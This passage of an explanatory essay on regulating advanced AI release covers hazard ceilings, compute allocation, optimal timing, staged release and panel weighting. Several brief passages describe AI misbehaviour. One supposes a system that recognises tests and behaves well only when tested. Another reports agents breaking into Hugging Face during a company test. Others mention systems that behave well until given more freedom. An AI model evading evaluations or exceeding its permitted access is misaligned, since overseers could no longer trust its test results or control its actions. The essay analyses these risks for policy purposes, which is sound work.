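| 7.5 months of safety research, then delayed development | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 12-month policy gains safety by delaying services to customers, who receive nothing until month 30. Much larger services follow, which keeps the loss over five years to 13 percent. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, the shorter policy would be enough, and the loss would be less than a third as large. Better measurements of safety research could therefore be very valuable even if they did not improve the research itself.

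The ceiling and the deadline alone do little to limit the total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77.2 percent chance of a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The chance is 8 percent under the particular policy because that policy keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the period.

If safety research is less productive than expected, a ceiling on hazard leads to longer delays. In Gan's simulations, the ceiling delays development by 25 months at half the fitted productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix shares of computing power instead let development finish on the planned date, but at higher risk. If safety research did nothing, the minimum shares for customers and safety research would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because they would lengthen the time spent with dangerous systems.

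Most of these figures depend on the judgments behind them. The AI Futures Project offered 75 and 40 percent "for the sake of example", and the fitted productivity comes from the difference between them. Gan reports that other people's estimates are lower, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. When he lowers the full-speed risk, his minimum productivity stays the same only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If we leave the ceiling at 0.0492 and reduce the full-speed risk to 25 percent, the minimum falls from 57 to about 35 percent of the fitted value.

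Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The working paper's model assumes that the regulator can measure the hazard, that the company obeys, and that the danger ends once the most capable system is complete. The inequality may be the more lasting contribution, since anyone can use it with different numbers. A regulator who promises a ceiling and a deadline without a minimum figure for the productivity of safety research may be promising something impossible.

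### Choosing a rule without weights

A regulator who cannot supply that figure could put weights on several possible values. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), instead uses minimax regret, which requires a list of possibilities but no weights. The list has 13 versions of how safety research might work. In some, it is half or a quarter as productive as the fitted value. In others, half of the knowledge becomes useless as systems improve, safety research also makes systems more capable, or the danger continues after development ends.

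The regulator must choose a fixed division of computing power before learning which version is true. Over the 18 months, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received at full speed. Gan compares 11,804 divisions and measures regret by the chance of a catastrophe.

The winning allocation puts 50 percent into capability research, 14.5 percent into safety research and 35.5 percent into customers. Its largest regret is 5.9 percentage points, in a version of the model where safety research also speeds up capability. Development would then finish sooner and customers would lose less, so a regulator who had known this could have put more into safety research.

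In the ten versions without this side effect, the chosen division's risk is within 0.01 percentage points of the lowest possible under the limit on lost services, so no set of weights on those ten would give a noticeably better choice. In this respect the division resembles limited operation at the plant with three models. Here the limit largely determines the choice, because in nearly every version the regulator wants as much safety research as the limit allows.

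The result above also assumes that customers can use all the computing power freed when capability research ends. This assumption matters more than those in the list. If customers can use none of that power, the chosen share for capability research falls from 50 to 41 percent.

A division with low regret can still leave a high risk. The chosen division leaves a 58 percent chance of a catastrophe in the baseline version and more than 99 percent in a version where the danger continues. Its regret in the second version is zero, because every other feasible division is at least as bad. Measuring regret in percentage points also hides large differences near certainty. A rule that leaves a 99.5 percent risk when 99 percent was possible has a regret of only half a point, although it halves the chance of survival. Gan accepts that a criterion based on cumulative hazard could rank the rules differently.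 Gan's study is also a working paper, calibrated to the same judgments as the first.

### Accepting high risks for people now alive

Both of Gan's papers assume that a lower risk of catastrophe is worth some delay. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much delay is in the interest of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) might cure disease and ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

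His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, their chance of dying each year falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure $x$, launching it immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching it if

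$$(1-x)\times1{,}400>40,$$

or if $x$ is below about 97 percent.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let $m_0$ be the annual death rate before the launch (1 in 40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and $g$ the rate at which research reduces the risk. Under these assumptions, expected life is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

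$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{g+m_0}.$$

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, $g$ is 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. If research halves the risk each year, the launch should wait until the risk is 3.4 percent. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the resulting delays.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
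|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

When safety research is unproductive, Gan's ceiling therefore leads to a longer delay, because the company must wait until the hazard is low enough. Bostrom's model can instead justify an immediate launch, because waiting achieves so little.

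One objection is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, but says that a full answer would have to consider them. In a footnote he cites his 2003 paper, which found that if future generations count, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. When Adrian Kent counted future generations in the collider case, his limit on acceptable risk became ten million times stricter. Two people who agree on every hazard and every weight can therefore still want very different ceilings if only one of them counts future generations.

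The result also depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the acceptable risk of an immediate launch would fall from 97 to 33 percent. Bostrom also considers people who value distant years less. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, an initial risk of 50 percent and no safety progress, their best choice changes from launching now to never launching.

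The simple timing model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, based on an average of 40 years left to live. The current rate is only about 0.75 percent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With that lower rate and the same 10 percent rate of safety progress, the acceptable risk at launch falls from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best delay is then several years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so this correction matters most for short delays.

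Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagree with Bostrom mostly about the facts. They think disaster is almost certain. If the initial risk is 99 percent and safety research makes no progress, never launching is also optimal in Bostrom's model.

Researchers also disagree about when to slow down. For many of his settings, Bostrom favours moving quickly to a very capable system and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. The AI Futures Project, too, most wants to slow the later stages, when the danger is greater and stronger systems can help with safety research.

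In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the beginning, when the existing system is least dangerous and new safety knowledge can protect everything that follows. Pausing then lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. By about month 17 of the 18, further delay adds more danger than it removes. The best start is as late as month 9 only if both safety research becomes three times as productive during development and half of any early knowledge is lost. Even then, the risk is 27 percent with a pause starting in month 9, compared with 30 percent with an immediate pause. The case for an early pause therefore depends heavily on how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems remains useful for stronger ones.

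## What the method requires, and whether AI release meets it

The argument for using weighted hazard models to set release thresholds for advanced AI is simple. Experts list the ways a release could cause a catastrophe and give each hazard model a weight. They then calculate the weighted mean hazard of each way of releasing the system, and the company may use any option whose mean is below a limit. This works only under five conditions:

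1. The listed models cover the serious possibilities.
2. The assessors can defend the weights, and interested parties cannot easily manipulate them.
3. At least one useful procedure is acceptable under every model with substantial weight.
4. Decision-makers fix the acceptance criterion before they see the results.
5. A warning comes before irreversible harm, early enough for people to act on it.

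The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

| Case | Models cover the possibilities | Defensible weights | Useful procedure | Criterion fixed first | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake design | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Rarely |
| Hurricane insurance | Partly | Weakly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Whaling quotas | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Usually |
| Duck seasons | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
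| Particle collider | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| AI release | No | No | Sometimes | Partly | Sometimes |

The duck managers come closest to meeting all five requirements, although their four original models all forecast too many ducks. They could tolerate that mistake because frequent counts let them adjust after a bad season. Earthquake engineers get little warning, but they can build for stronger shaking, which is safer under every model. A good procedure or an early warning can therefore make up for an incomplete list of models or doubtful weights. AI release is weak on both the list and the weights, so the argument depends mostly on the procedure and the warnings.

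### Unlisted failures

The strongest argument that AI release meets the first condition is that analysts don't have to foresee every detail. A few broad categories, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and unauthorised actions by the system, may cover most routes to a catastrophe, and a residual weight can cover the rest.

But broad categories make the hazards harder to estimate, and companies have not been thorough about the details. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. OpenAI built its test for attacks on surrounding infrastructure only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

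A company could use its own records to estimate how much its hazard list leaves out. Suppose it has recorded 40 serious incidents, including 6 that are each the only one of their kind. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at 6/40, or 15 percent. This is a better basis for a residual weight than a guess, but it is probably too low for a new system with new abilities. It also does not measure how likely an unlisted failure is to become a catastrophe.

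### Weights that decide the outcome

Explicit weights make existing beliefs about the dangers easier to criticise, which is a good reason to publish them. Using the weights to set a threshold requires more agreement than experts have. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on AI's most extreme risks, in which the 75th-percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate.

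Suppose the hazard of a full release is $10^{-5}$ a year under an optimistic model and $10^{-3}$ under a pessimistic one, and the limit is $10^{-4}$. The release passes only if the pessimistic model has less than about 9.1 percent of the weight. One reasonable expert might give it 5 percent and another 20 percent, so the result depends on who sets the weights. The developer usually has the most evidence and the most to gain from a release, and it could lower the weight from 10 to 9 percent, enough to pass, without falsifying anything.

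Asking more experts may not help much. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ experts is about as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent experts, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. AI researchers read the same papers and rely on many of the same tests, so a correlation this high is plausible.

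Test results can also mislead the assessors if a system recognises tests. Suppose they start with three models:

- The system is safe and never misbehaves (60 percent).
- It is dangerous and misbehaves in 1 percent of tests (30 percent).
- It is dangerous but recognises every test and behaves well (10 percent).

After 459 clean tests, Bayes' rule lowers the second model's weight to 0.4 percent. The safe model's weight rises to 85 percent, but the third model's weight also rises, from 10 to 14 percent. Explicit weights are useful because they show which danger the tests have not reduced.

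Weights based on experience also take time to build up, and companies replace their systems within months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Suppose experience with each system doubles the odds in favour of the optimistic model, but only half of the accumulated evidence, measured in log odds, applies to the next system. If the odds start even, they never exceed 4 to 1, however many systems the company releases. The pessimistic model therefore keeps at least 20 percent of the weight, more than twice the limit for the release in the example. If all the evidence carried over, ten systems would bring the odds to 1,024 to 1.

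The assessors can reduce this problem by defining models around mechanisms instead of products. For example, evidence about how criminals get past identity checks probably remains useful when a company updates its system.

### Procedures and criteria

AI release seems more likely to meet the third condition, because a company can restrict a release instead of cancelling it. Under the central guesses of Anterola and colleagues, limiting Mythos Preview to vetted users would cut the expected harm from cyber misuse by more than 99 percent, while security teams could still use it to find flaws. Like limited operation of the plant in the three-model example, a restricted release gives up some benefit but avoids most of the possible loss.

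However, restricting who can use a system mainly reduces misuse. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a company test, so having fewer customers would not have prevented the break-in. To reduce the hazard of unauthorised action, the company has to restrict what the system can do, for instance by cutting off its internet access, and this may remove much of its value. For loss of control, Gan found that if safety research was not productive enough, no rule could both keep the hazard below a ceiling and meet a deadline.

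The third condition doesn't eliminate the argument about weights either, since someone must decide how much weight is "substantial". If the cut-off is 5 percent, experts can still disagree about whether a model deserves 4 percent or 6 percent. But the disagreement matters less if the restricted release is also acceptable under that model.

The fourth condition is the easiest to meet, because companies and regulators could choose to meet it. Companies already meet it for many capability thresholds, but less often for the remaining risk, as with GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

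Choosing the criterion after seeing the results can make an unsafe release much more likely. Suppose each of three reasonable criteria has an independent 10 percent chance of passing an unsafe system. A company that can pick whichever gives the best result has a 27 percent chance of passing it.

One objection is that tests may reveal a danger that a fixed criterion does not cover. Decision-makers could address this with a rule that lets them tighten a criterion at any time but loosen it only for systems they have not yet tested. An overly strict criterion would then delay a good system, but probably not for long if the company develops a new system every few months.

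### Staged release

Staged release is the procedure most likely to satisfy both the third and the fifth conditions. A company might begin with a hundred vetted organisations, then admit paying customers, and finally open the system to everyone. It would decide in advance how long each stage lasts and which incidents would stop or reverse the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers and defenders can monitor use at each stage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about its risks before a wider release.

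The chance that a warning comes before a catastrophe depends on how common warnings are relative to catastrophes. Suppose a dangerous system would cause, on average, twenty visible warnings, such as attacks that defenders stop, for every catastrophe. If both rates are proportional to use, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 1 in 21, whether the system has a hundred users or a hundred million. With a thousand warnings per catastrophe, the chance is 1 in 1,001.

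A small first stage still helps by limiting the danger while people react. If it takes a month to notice a warning and withdraw the system, that month adds a hazard of 1 percent at full release but only 0.05 percent at a twentieth of full use. But warnings would also come more slowly at the small stage, on average one every 100 months instead of one every five. A three-month trial at that scale would have a 97 percent chance of ending without a warning even though the system was dangerous.

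A trial without warnings is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the company makes warnings more likely. It can choose users who look for problems, pay people to report near misses, and investigate failures too small to cause harm. These measures increase the number of warnings per catastrophe, and that ratio matters more than the size of the trial.

Staging fails if the danger appears only at a large scale, if the system behaves well until it has more freedom, or if a company takes a step it cannot reverse. The clearest example of an irreversible step is letting anyone download the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The industry calls these numbers "weights", but "parameters" avoids confusion with the weights on hazard models.

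A company that hosts its own system can monitor users, update the safeguards and withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company loses these controls over every downloaded copy. Other people can retrain the copy, remove its safeguards or connect it to tools without the developer's knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall all the copies, and developers cannot guarantee that users will install a fix. Hidden marks in the parameters may help investigators trace a copy, but not recall it.

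Published parameters also have large benefits, including independent audits, private use and less dependence on a few companies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes several degrees of openness, with each system's degree based on demonstrated safety. A hosted trial could be an early stage, but it would test the system with its safeguards in place. To learn what an attacker could do with the published version, the company also has to test copies with the safeguards removed.

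Restricting one hosted system may also provide only temporary protection. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that downloadable systems are six months to a year behind the best hosted ones. If that gap holds, defenders have about that long to prepare before anyone can download a system with similar abilities.

### Rules that need less agreement

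Some economists have looked for rules a regulator can use even if a company knows more than she does and disagrees with her about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. In their model, the company cannot undo what it has developed, learns at least as much as the regulator as it develops the technology, and is less cautious than she is. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly how much risk it will accept.

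They show that an *adaptive sandbox* gives the best worst-case guarantee in this situation. The regulator sets a limit on how far the company may go, charges no extra tax below it, and adjusts the limit as her own information changes.

Suppose that $l$ units of deployment give society a benefit of $2l$ if the technology is beneficial and a loss of $l^2$ if it is harmful. If the regulator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is beneficial, the expected value is

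$$0.8\times2l-0.2\times l^2.$$

The expected value to society is highest at 4 units, where it equals 3.2. A company that bears only half of the harm would prefer 8 units, where the expected value to society is zero. If the regulator expects to learn nothing more, she sets the limit at 4.

The guarantee holds because the regulator is more cautious than the company. If the company gets bad news and stops at 3 units, the regulator would also have wanted to stop had she known. If it gets no such news, it continues to 4 units, the level she would have chosen herself. On average, society therefore does at least as well as if she had controlled the technology directly, whatever the company learns.

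Without a firm limit, the worst case is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*, in which the company becomes just confident enough to continue, although the regulator would stop if she had the same information. This is likely when the possible harm is rare and extreme, because every month without a disaster makes the company more confident. The same effect helped the company that passed the 1 percent hazard cap by waiting.

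*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the result to a regulator and a company that also learn over time. The limit becomes a cap on how far the company may go in each period. Slowing down now means the company can still stop later if bad news arrives. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy halfway. If the company stops early, she can infer that it has probably had bad news, so it cannot win a looser limit by stalling.

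These results mean the regulator doesn't need to know what the company will learn, but she still needs a starting belief about the danger. In the models, the company is assumed to share that belief. In the example, she would set the limit at 1 unit if she thought the chance of a beneficial technology was 50 percent, and at 9 units if she thought it was 90 percent. People who disagree about the weights would therefore disagree about the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic debate where to set the limit and who should decide. The regulator must also be able to measure the level of deployment and enforce the limit.

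Guerreiro and colleagues allow the developer and the regulator to start with different beliefs. Under their two-stage rule, the regulator permits a full release at once if she thinks the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise she requires a beta test with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the system.

The size of the trial balances what people can learn from it against the harm it may do. Let $N$ be the population, $\kappa$ the number of users who would guarantee an informative result, and $\Lambda$ the future value of that information divided by the immediate cost of adding a user. With $m$ users, the chance of an informative result is $(m/\kappa)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is below one. The best size, up to a maximum of $\kappa$, is

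$$m=\kappa\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For example, let $N$ be one million, $\kappa$ be 100,000 and $\alpha$ be 0.5. If the regulator puts $\Lambda$ at 0.1, she allows 25,000 users, which gives a 50 percent chance of an informative result. A more optimistic developer who puts $\Lambda$ at 0.2 would choose 100,000 users.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes work less well when the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. An optimistic developer expects to pay little under a tax on actual damage, and a tax that corrects for optimism gives the developer a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users avoids both problems because it depends only on the regulator's beliefs. But the limit is optimal only according to those beliefs, so the result does not help if they are badly wrong.

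The rule also assumes that the regulator can withdraw the system after the trial. If the first release is irreversible, the two stages become a single decision to approve or forbid it. Treating the release this way is fair when the company publishes the system's parameters without a trial, but too pessimistic when it runs a hosted trial first, because the regulator can still learn something before the irreversible step.

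There is little evidence on how well such rules work in practice. Financial regulators have run sandboxes for about a decade, but *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds evidence of benefits only for the participating companies. This experience is only partly relevant, because many sandboxes relaxed existing rules, whereas a mandatory AI trial would add a restriction.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, rely more directly on updated beliefs. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. They also find that if the possible damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. The published version (2024) states this result for damage that is both proportional and large. A more productive technology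 would do more damage if it turned out to be harmful, so waiting for information is more valuable.

Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that this approach assumes a known learning process that everyone can observe, with the company holding no private information. It is therefore a better fit for a danger that public research can gradually reveal than for one that only the developer can study. It also assumes that people learn while they wait. If they learn mainly by using the technology, a long delay may teach them very little, and a reversible trial would be better.

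### Who assigns the weights?

All these approaches depend on someone's beliefs, so it matters whose they are. Developers know their systems best but have an interest in low estimates. A regulator is more accountable to the public but usually has less information and may face political pressure. An independent panel has less to gain from the answer, but it depends on the developer for evidence, and its experts may all have learned from the same sources.

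Banks have a similar problem with the financial models they use to measure their risks. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK rules, which make a bank's board accountable for its models and require independent validators to challenge them. Regulators tightened their rules after the 2008 financial crisis, when mathematical sophistication had given banks what a Bank of England review called "false assurance".

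For AI, it seems best to divide the work so that nobody can change both the estimate and the standard it has to meet. The developer would propose hazard models and hand over the evidence, including unfavourable results. An independent panel would add missing models and assign the weights, and the regulator would set the acceptance criterion.

The panel also needs a rule for combining its members' views. Suppose five members give the pessimistic model weights of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 percent, and a full release passes if the combined weight is below 9.1 percent. The mean is 9.6 percent, so the release fails, but it would pass if the most worried member lowered their weight from 30 to 27 percent. The median is 5 percent, so under that rule the release passes, and neither the most worried member nor a very confident optimist could change the result by exaggerating. But the release would still pass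 if the two most worried members were certain that the pessimistic model was right.

The panel can often avoid this choice by first looking for a procedure that passes under every member's weights. If a restricted release has a hazard of $5\times10^{-5}$ even under the pessimistic model, all five can accept it and disagree only about full release. The regulator could then allow the restricted version for a limited time while the company collects evidence on the pessimistic model, much as the whaling committee does with variants that are "acceptable with research".

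If the members still disagree by the deadline, the regulator needs a default, like the whaling committee's medium rank. For AI, the default could be to continue the restricted release, which limits the damage if the pessimists are right and gives the company a reason to produce better evidence. But this default also lets a stubborn minority delay a safe system, so the regulator should set the default, and the evidence that would overturn it, before anyone knows which company it will affect.
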